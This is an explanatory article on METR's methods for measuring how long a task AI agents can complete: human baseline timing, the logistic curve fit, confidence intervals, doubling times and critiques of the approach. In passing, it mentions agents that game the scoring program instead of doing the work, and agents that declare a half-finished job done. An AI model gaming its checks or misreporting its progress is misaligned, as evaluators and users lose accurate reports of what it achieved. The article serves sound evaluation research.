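# Measuring AI Agents on Long Tasks, and the Limits of Expert Judgement

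## Why long tasks are hard to measure

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. To repair a faulty program, for example, an agent opens the files, changes some code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Agents now attempt work that takes skilled people hours, days or weeks. Researchers have no agreed measure of how well agents perform on long tasks, meaning those that would take a skilled person several hours or more.

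The best-known attempts to build one come from METR (pronounced "meter", short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began in 2023 as a spin-off from another AI safety nonprofit and had about 30 staff in Berkeley, California, according to a 2026 profile in The Indian Express. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies, but they give it large amounts of free usage for its tests. It also needs their permission to study unreleased models, which limits its independence.

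### From exam questions to dependent steps

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, which researchers call the harness or scaffold. The harness supplies the tools, memory and instructions, runs the model in a loop, and retries when something fails. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks and found repeatedly that the harness, more than the model, limited how long a task an agent could finish. The same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A score on a long task therefore measures the model and harness together, and either can cause a poor score.

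The steps of a long task depend on one another, whereas an exam question is self-contained and has a known answer. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of METR's test tasks, which is to write software that matches payments from different time zones and in different currencies without processing any of them twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and human experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. If a programmer makes a wrong assumption about time zones in the first hour, the matching rules they write in the twentieth can be wrong too.

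An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can never repair an error has about a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step task (0.99 to the power of 100) and less than a 1% chance of finishing a 500-step task. If it notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, those chances rise to about 90% and 61%. Real steps differ in difficulty and errors tend to cluster, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show why recovering from mistakes matters much more on a long task than on a short one, and why a high score on single questions predicts little about performance on a long task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly found that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. The typical failures Chen and colleagues list are losing track of an earlier decision, drifting away from the goal, and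 declaring a half-finished job done.

Long tasks in real workplaces differ from exams in two further ways. First, their goals are often unclear at the start and change along the way, as the journalist Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Colleagues may even disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well. Second, the results take time to check. A reviewer may need hours to decide whether a large program is sound, and it may take months to find out whether a new research direction is good.

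### Three lengths that are easy to confuse

"Long" can refer to the time a person would need, the time the agent runs, or the number of steps it takes.

Evaluators measure a task's difficulty by its human time, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's headline figure, the time horizon, is the human time of tasks at which a model should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects outright the reading that this figure is the time an agent can work unattended. Many readers take it that way, and the profile in The Indian Express frames the question as how long agents could work before getting stuck.

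Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR, partly because they write code faster and partly because they take fewer actions. They often produce in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error, and they have less to look up. A long running time doesn't necessarily show much about an agent's ability. Anthropic said in late 2025 that its model Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat application, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* That figure doesn't show how long a team of programmers would have needed, or how often the attempt would succeed.

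Chen and colleagues use "horizon" to mean the number of successive decisions and actions that lead from a task's starting state to its completion. Errors accumulate over these steps in the arithmetic above. Chen and colleagues distinguish the horizon from two properties of the system doing the work, which are how much text a model can take in at once and whether information survives from one session to the next. A harness can get a model with a short reading window through a task of many steps by summarising as it goes, at some risk of losing a detail that matters later.

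METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR does not consider a task long just because it involves a lot of work. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could divide them up.

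### Why benchmarks favour short, tidy tasks

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items with a common scoring rule. For years, the standard benchmark resembled a school exam. Lee uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics, to show how such a test becomes less useful over time. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, when random guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately, and AI companies have stopped reporting the results. Researchers call a test saturated when models solve so much of it that it no longer shows the limits of their ability or the differences between them.

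The usual remedy is to write a harder test. The lead author of MMLU helped write one, *Humanity's Last Exam*. The best score on it rose from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. But harder questions of this type still have a single answer, and a computer can mark them in bulk.

Automatic scoring matters even more for agents, because they succeed at some tasks on one attempt and fail on the next. It makes it feasible for METR to run each task six times, or about 1,000 runs for one model. An evaluation still takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing, and human reviewers have to check whether the agent in a suspicious run gamed the scoring program instead of doing the work.

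This convenience makes the tasks less realistic. HCAST, one of the task collections that METR uses, has unambiguous instructions and a simple scoring formula for each task, and no task requires the agent to deal with another person, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale of 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and none exceeded 8, while writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15. METR has also acknowledged that few of its tasks involve scarce resources or penalize mistakes. In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Witkin argues that because of these and other faults, the benchmark provides almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

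That verdict is too harsh for ranking models on the same tasks, since all of them face the same artificial conditions. It is fairer for predictions about ordinary work. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it.

The way companies train models is a second source of this bias. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check success. It has driven large gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Models may therefore improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to benchmark, and a rising score would overstate their progress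 elsewhere. METR looked for such a gap in its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026; AI R&D is the research and engineering by which companies develop AI systems). In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Two or three tasks of this kind are too few to establish the size of the gap, but the result is consistent with the argument.

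### What length costs

To know how long a task takes people, an evaluator has to pay people to do it. Each timed attempt is called a baseline, and Lee reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour for one. At that rate, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs at least $2,000, and averaging even three attempts costs at least $6,000. Scarce specialists may well charge more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a study of AI research costs in which METR assumed $150 an hour for skilled labour, which would bring the three attempts to $18,000.

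| Human time of the task | Three attempts at $50 an hour | Three attempts at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $150 | $450 |
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $3,600 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $18,000 |
| 160 hours | $24,000 | $72,000 |

These costs assume that every expert succeeds. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so an evaluator pays for a failed week of work but gets no usable time from it. If half the experts fail, an evaluator needs six attempts to get three usable times, and the 40-hour task costs between $12,000 and $36,000. Twenty such tasks would cost $240,000 at the lower rate. Running the agents adds to the cost. In the study with the $150 rate, METR allowed each agent up to $10,000 per run, so six runs at that limit would cost $60,000 for one task and one model.

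A large AI company or a government could easily pay for all this, so money is probably a smaller obstacle than recruitment. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for tasks that take several weeks, since many would have to leave their jobs to take part. For some tasks, METR already makes do with experts' estimates instead of measured times.

The tests also become outdated quickly. In April 2026, Lee said the longest tasks in METR's collection were about 30 hours long and thought that tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours would keep the method useful for at least a couple of years. But according to The Indian Express, the length of the tasks that models could complete, measured by how long they take people, was by then doubling every three to four months. Going from 30 hours to 160 takes about two and a half doublings, which is less than a year even at four months each. Each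 further doubling of task length also doubles the price of an attempt.

### Who needs an answer, and two ways to get one

Developers need a way to measure performance on long tasks because some of their safety commitments depend on what their models can do. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and has promised stronger security and internal monitoring by the time it gets there. In August 2026 it said that it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, so Anthropic could have been on either side of its threshold.

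Independent evaluators such as METR have to judge claims like these for themselves. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Governments use the same measurements. The *International AI Safety Report*, backed by 30 countries, needed an update within its first year because the field had moved so fast. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cite the growing length of the tasks that agents complete as part of the evidence of that speed.

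Forecasters use task length to predict when AI might take over whole kinds of work. This makes their forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, published predictions for 2026 in January and conceded within weeks, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that the ones about software engineering looked much too conservative. By contrast, the writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring selects clearly defined tasks, and that forecasts based on them greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research.

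Evaluators have responded to the shortage of good measurements in two ways. One is to build longer tests. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described its enlarged task collection as nearly saturated, and the November update added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. The other is to ask skilled users, through surveys and interviews, what a model can do. These users have seen the model work on unclear, interconnected jobs that no test contains, and an interview takes an hour, while a baseline can take a week. But users can misjudge what they have seen. In a 2025 METR trial, software developers believed AI tools had made them faster, although the recorded times showed they had worked more slowly.

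## How a task is given a length in human time

METR measures the length of a test task by timing skilled people while they do it. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task, so any error in the human times becomes an error in the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for METR's first suite of about 170 tasks. METR kept the procedure when it enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026.

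### Where the tasks come from

The suite combines three collections.

| Collection | Tasks in the 2025 suite | Human time | Who made the timed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR employees |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Outside contractors |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Outside contractors |

SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of single steps, such as choosing which of four files most likely contains a password. METR wrote them to score models as old as GPT-2, from 2019, which cannot complete longer tasks. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) provides nearly all the tasks that take people more than a minute. One is to fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes about 9 minutes. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and to write a script that does it.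 An eight-hour task is to write custom code for a graphics processor so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster.

RE-Bench contains open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as restoring as much of a damaged language model's performance as possible. METR set the length of these problems at eight hours instead of measuring it. Testers had eight hours to get the best score they could, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. The testers could use AI tools, so this target score may be somewhat too high.

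### The testers and their pay

For HCAST, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin, citing the paper that introduced HCAST, adds that METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and that 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each. The professionals worked in the same computing environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

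According to Witkin, testers earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who completed a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all testers spent on it. The fastest tester also received their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. If testers averaged four hours on a task, someone earning $100 an hour would receive an extra $200 for completing it and another $400 for being the fastest.

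Witkin finds it bizarre to pay people by the hour in a study of how long work takes, since slow work earns more. The bonuses weaken this objection but don't remove it. In the four-hour example, a tester who could finish in two hours would gain about $200 by stretching the work to four, but would put the $400 bonus at risk. Working slowly therefore makes sense for a tester who expects to miss the bonus anyway, but not for one who expects to be the fastest. Kwa and colleagues say the scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early, so that they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

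The SWAA questions needed another timing method because starting and submitting an ordinary attempt takes seconds to tens of seconds. METR employees answered them in a web application that started the clock after the general instructions and stopped it at the response. Each question got three or four attempts.

### Turning several times into one length

METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For *n* times, this is the *n*th root of their product:

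T = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean suits quantities that vary by ratio, as when one person needs half the usual time and another needs double. METR's times roughly followed this pattern, and their geometric mean predicted the models' results better than the ordinary average did. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher than geometric means.

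Dropping the failures can matter more. In an invented example, four engineers try a task. One finishes in 1 hour, another finishes in 4 hours, and the other two give up after 5 and 8 hours.

| Rule | Length of the task |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the two successes (METR's rule) | 2 hours |
| Ordinary average of the two successes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Geometric mean of all four, counting failures up to the moment of giving up | 3 hours 33 minutes |

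The bottom figure is a minimum, because the two who gave up would have needed longer than they had already spent. METR's rule therefore gives this task a length that is at least 44% too short. But counting failures can also produce a wrong estimate. If one engineer had lost interest after 10 minutes instead of working for 5 hours, the same calculation would give 1 hour 31 minutes, which is less than METR's figure, even though the task would be no easier. Survival analysis, a statistical method from medical research, avoids this by treating a failure after 5 hours only as evidence that the task takes more than 5 hours. METR acknowledges that this method would increase its estimates of task length.

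Kwa and colleagues dropped failed attempts for two reasons. Many testers failed because they lacked the right expertise or gave up for no clear reason, and such failures are weak evidence of how hard a task is for a model. Working out how the chance of success on each task rises with the time spent would also have taken far more attempts. However, Kwa and colleagues kept only 286 of about 460 attempts on the HCAST tasks, and the success rate on longer tasks was often below 50%. They expect their length estimates for those longer tasks to be too short, which would make the models look weaker than they are.

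This rule also lowers an agent's score when it fails a task, but ignores people's failures when setting the task's length. When Kwa and colleagues scored the testers the same way as the agents, the testers had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider that figure artificially low because so many people quit early. They are probably right, but a model with a two-hour horizon still hasn't necessarily matched a professional who works for two hours.

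### Most of the longest tasks have no measured time

Kwa and colleagues used timed attempts for 148 tasks and researchers' estimates for another 21, all from HCAST. The researchers based these estimates on informal trial runs and on similar tasks with known times. In its January 2026 revision, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks from the suite and changed the human time of 26. The revision more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but the number with measured times fell.

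| | 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks with an estimated length | 21 (12%) | about 66 (29%) |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with a measured length | 6 (43%) | 5 (16%) |

The 29% figure comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians. Tasks typically had about four human attempts. METR used an expert's estimate when it had no usable times, for instance because too few people had succeeded.

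Kwa and colleagues checked such estimates on six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Annotators had expected four of the repairs to take less than 15 minutes, but METR's contractors needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The other two, estimated at one to four hours, took between two and three hours. Six tasks are too few to show that estimates are reliable for hard tasks and unreliable for easy ones. The annotators were also estimating for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, so part of the gap may come from the contractors' unfamiliarity with it rather than from bad estimates.

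METR argues that errors of this kind hardly affect the long-run trend. When Kwa and colleagues deliberately added random errors to individual task lengths, the trend changed little. A bias that grows with length is more worrying, but the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks' lengths by a factor of two, only one of those doublings would be spurious.

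The same error would distort a measurement of progress over a single year far more. Under the January 2026 revision, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year. That is about 2.4 doublings, so a twofold error at the upper end could account for one of them. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, and METR accepts it in the January note. The concern is greater for the far longer tasks that METR added in November 2026, which are even harder to time.

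### The same task for a newcomer and a maintainer

Even an accurately measured time depends on how well the person knows the code. Maintainers, who look after a code base, know where things are and which faults have come up before, while an outside contractor has to find out. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues compared the time maintainers had needed for real jobs in one of METR's own code bases with the time contractors took.

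| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a step that fails because of a missing file | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1.0 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Complete one half of a two-part request | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1.0 |
| Add simple comments to 10 files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

A score of 1.0 means the maintainers would have accepted the work unchanged, and 0.75 means they had only minor complaints. The contractor who worked on the statistical procedure scored 0.25, so the work still needed changes before anyone could use it. The real gap on that job is therefore larger than the table shows.

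The contractors' times were a better guide to what agents could do. OpenAI's model o1 had a time horizon of about 39 minutes, so it should have had little trouble with a five-minute job. It failed all eight of its attempts to add the comments, and two other models did no better. Those failures are much less surprising given that the job took the contractor 93 minutes.

This evidence comes from three models, all since replaced, and a handful of jobs. Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the code base's tools, whereas the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. The two groups' results could diverge as models improve at one of these things and not the other.

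On its page of current results, METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. It says its times probably overestimate how long experts need in their everyday jobs. The gap should be smaller in the test suite than in METR's own code base, because METR designed the suite's tasks to require little background knowledge. Even so, researchers who watched recordings of 50 attempts found that testers spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information.

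The testers were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which has the opposite effect of shortening the measured times. METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be even faster. A task's length is therefore the time a skilled outsider takes, and it can't be converted into an employee's working hours with a single factor.

### Objections to the testers and the tasks

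Witkin argues that times from about three successful attempts per task, made by people in METR's own professional circle, cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone all people. METR replied to its critics collectively in a January note, without naming Witkin or Marcus. It concedes that it has only a few times for each task with measured times, and that different choices about human times could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. METR considers its choices reasonable and thinks their consistency matters most.

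If METR's testers took 30% less time than typical engineers on every task, all task lengths and horizons would be 30% too short, but the ranking of the models and the growth rate of the horizons would stay the same. Witkin's objection matters more for absolute figures, such as a claim that a model can do four hours of a typical engineer's work. It would also affect the trend if the testers were unusually fast on tasks of some lengths but not others, and three timings per task are too few to rule that out.

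His complaint that the tasks are contrived starts from limitations that METR itself listed, including environments that stay the same unless the agent acts on them. Witkin thinks METR should have made its headline result the success rate on the messier half of the tasks, where, he says, no model exceeded 30%. Kwa and colleagues concede that, at a given length, each additional point on the messiness scale lowered agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points, so human time leaves out part of what makes a task hard for them. (The researchers had picked factors they expected to trouble models, which may exaggerate the effect.)

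METR replies that progress was similar on the messier and tidier halves of the suite. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025, so a ceiling of 30% can't hold for those shorter tasks. But even the messier half is tidy compared with most real projects. These results therefore support the trend within the suite but provide little evidence about work outside it.

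Witkin also points out that some tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. He could trace 35 of the 46 groups of related HCAST tasks in the 2025 suite, and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks without public solutions. If a model has memorized a solution, the time a human needs for the task no longer indicates how hard it is for the model, which can recall a solution to an eight-hour task as easily as one to a ten-minute task. Witkin doesn't show how often models relied on memorized solutions.

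### Does human time measure difficulty for a model?

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the care that went into METR's tasks but called the scale arbitrary. The time needed to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, while the time needed to answer a question also depends on the reasoning it requires and what the person already knows. Marcus and Davis thought that someone could assemble two reasonable sets of tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would get half right on each. They concluded that the four-minute horizon METR had given GPT-4 was meaningless. They also asked where songwriting would go on the scale, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen spent about five years on "Hallelujah".

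METR largely accepts the point for comparisons between kinds of work. In its January note, it says that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, and it puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. It also mentions an OpenAI result that it has no explanation for. When OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, presumably a rough guide to the hours involved, didn't predict whether models succeeded.

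Within METR's own suite, human time predicts difficulty fairly well. Kwa and colleagues found that it accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in the models' average success rates, although task lengths ranged from one second to 30 hours, and such a wide range makes a strong relationship easier to find. Individual tasks can still depart from this pattern. In one experiment, the researchers gave files and folders meaningless names and asked for a fact from one of the documents. Human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original question had referred to a report by a slightly wrong name, and o1 often searched for that name without success. The new question left the name out, so o1 searched more broadly.

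Nguyen and Fithian tested the relationship more thoroughly by estimating how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

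GPT-4's four-minute horizon falls in this flat stretch, where a small change in the tasks can change the horizon a lot. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Marcus and Davis therefore had good reason to object to the GPT-4 figure. The stretch may be flat because testers spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time on 5- to 15-minute tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This adds to the human time without making the task much harder for a model. Their objection is weaker for tasks longer than half an hour, where difficulty does rise with length, but METR had to estimate the length of most of the longest tasks.

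## How pass and fail results become a time horizon

METR runs an agent on each task several times, usually six to eight, and records every run as a pass or a fail. Some tasks are scored on a scale, for instance by how much faster the agent made a program. METR counts a run on these tasks as a pass if the score reaches a level chosen to represent human performance. When Kwa and colleagues tried giving partial credit instead, the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. They think this overestimates the horizon, because an agent can reach an average score of 50% more easily than it can match human performance in half its runs.

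### The curve and its two parameters

METR fits a curve to these results for each model separately. If people need a time t for a task, the model's predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon. For a task of exactly that length, t/h equals 1 and p comes out at one half. The other parameter, β (beta), sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The term (t/h)^β is the odds of failure, meaning the number of failures to expect for each success, so doubling a task's length multiplies those odds by 2^β. Statisticians call this a logistic curve. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

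horizon at rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a success rate of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A steeper curve brings the 80% horizon closer to the 50% horizon, h.

A computer finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. The suite's roughly 230 tasks fall into about 80 families of one to 20 related tasks each. To give similar tasks less influence on the fit, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Dropping the weighting changes the horizons by less than 10%.

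Examiners use a similar curve in item response theory, a method that estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together. METR estimates only the model's ability and measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes humans.

### A worked example

METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, on the original suite of 170 tasks. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the steepness:

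β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.585

The formula then predicts success at any other length.

| Human time of the task | Odds of failure, (t/h)^β | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 0.40 | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.00 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1.35 | 43% |
| 16 hours | 2.02 | 33% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of less than five hours should still succeed on about two in five eight-hour tasks, and should fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks.

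With this β, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.5. The figures in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) imply an average factor of about 1.8 for the original suite, so Opus 4.5 had a flatter curve than most models. That study excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if the factor was below 1.28 for more than half of the models, because length then predicted success too weakly for a time horizon to be very meaningful.

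METR has since revised the example's figures. In January 2026, it moved its tests to new software and measured a horizon of 4 hours 30 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the old tasks. Enlarging the suite to 228 tasks then raised this to 5 hours 20 minutes. A correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Newer models have longer horizons than Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours after the correction. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

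### What the error bars cover

The December estimate for Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates having collected a different set of tasks. A program draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, so some families may appear several times and others not at all. It draws tasks within each chosen family in the same way, then runs within each task. It recalculates the weights, fits a new curve and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times in the 2025 paper. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

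The program draws whole families first because an agent tends to pass or fail related tasks together. Drawing single tasks would overstate how much independent evidence the suite contains.

Kwa wrote in METR's January note that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The larger suite narrowed the interval, which now runs from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and it affects all models alike, because a suite with many easy tasks raises every model's horizon. The growth rate is therefore more certain than any single horizon. Comparisons between two models are only a little more precise than the separate estimates, and Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

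The interval does not account for errors in the human times or for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. METR examined both in March 2026.

### A mistake in the fit, and other possible curves

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program included a regularization penalty that grew with the square of β. Such penalties often help stop a curve from fitting noise, but this one made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the suite, so most of the evidence about it comes from tasks shorter than its horizon. If the curve through those passes is too flat, it falls to 50% at too long a task length, which makes the horizon too long. For weak models, the same error makes the 50% horizon too short. Correcting the error lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes.

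METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. Some allowed for a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, and others, such as a rolling average, assumed no particular shape for the curve. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most of them lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon.

The main cause is occasional failure on very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so each failure counts heavily against the fit, and the program flattens the whole curve to reduce that penalty. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so little evidence constrains the far end of the curve. To show the effect, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon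 fell from 12 hours to 9.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's curve after the correction | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| All runs under 15 minutes counted as passes | 9 h | just over 2 h | about 4 |
| Same steepness for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 36 min | 5 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min | 8 |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6 |

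METR also tested which curve best predicted a model's results on a family of tasks left out of the fit. The version with the same steepness for every model did best, which favours a time horizon nearer 8 hours than 12 for Opus 4.6. But all of these figures differ by much less than the width of a typical confidence interval.

The adjustment for errors in human times is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks that appear longest are often ones whose times are too high. To correct for this, METR added more random error to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. On average this lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, but METR cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60%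 reduction. The adjustment also leaves out failed human attempts. Including them would raise the estimated lengths of the long tasks, so the two errors may partly cancel.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, they were more than ten times shorter. This suggests that newer models can sometimes do much harder tasks, but their reliability on moderately hard ones has not improved as much.

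The table gives reason to doubt this interpretation. Three of the four alternative analyses bring the ratio for Opus 4.6 back to between four and six, so much of the apparent change may come from how METR fits the curve. Both horizons are also calculated from the same h and β, so they are not separate measurements. If an agent improves only on very hard tasks, its fitted curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though it has not become worse at any task.

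Higher success rates are harder still to estimate. With the December figures for Opus 4.5, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that number mostly reflects the assumed shape of the curve. Kwa estimates that measuring it properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Yet some work is worth giving to an agent only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

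### How fast horizons double

To measure growth, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The first estimate, for models from GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in 2025, was a doubling every 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days. Later estimates depend on where the line starts and which suite the horizons come from.

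| Models released since | Original suite | January 2026 suite | Yearly growth, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the January figure for the whole period reuses their old horizons.

Moving the start from 2019 to 2024 roughly halves the doubling time, and changing the suite shortens it by about another fifth. METR retested only some of the models on the new suite, so the two sets of models only partly overlap. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the estimates for GPT-4 fell, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

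The March correction affects the doubling time less than it affects the horizons of single models. Cutting a horizon by 20% removes about a third of one doubling, and the horizon of Opus 4.5 is six doublings above that of GPT-4o, a 2024 model with a horizon of about five minutes. The correction would therefore lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only about five days.

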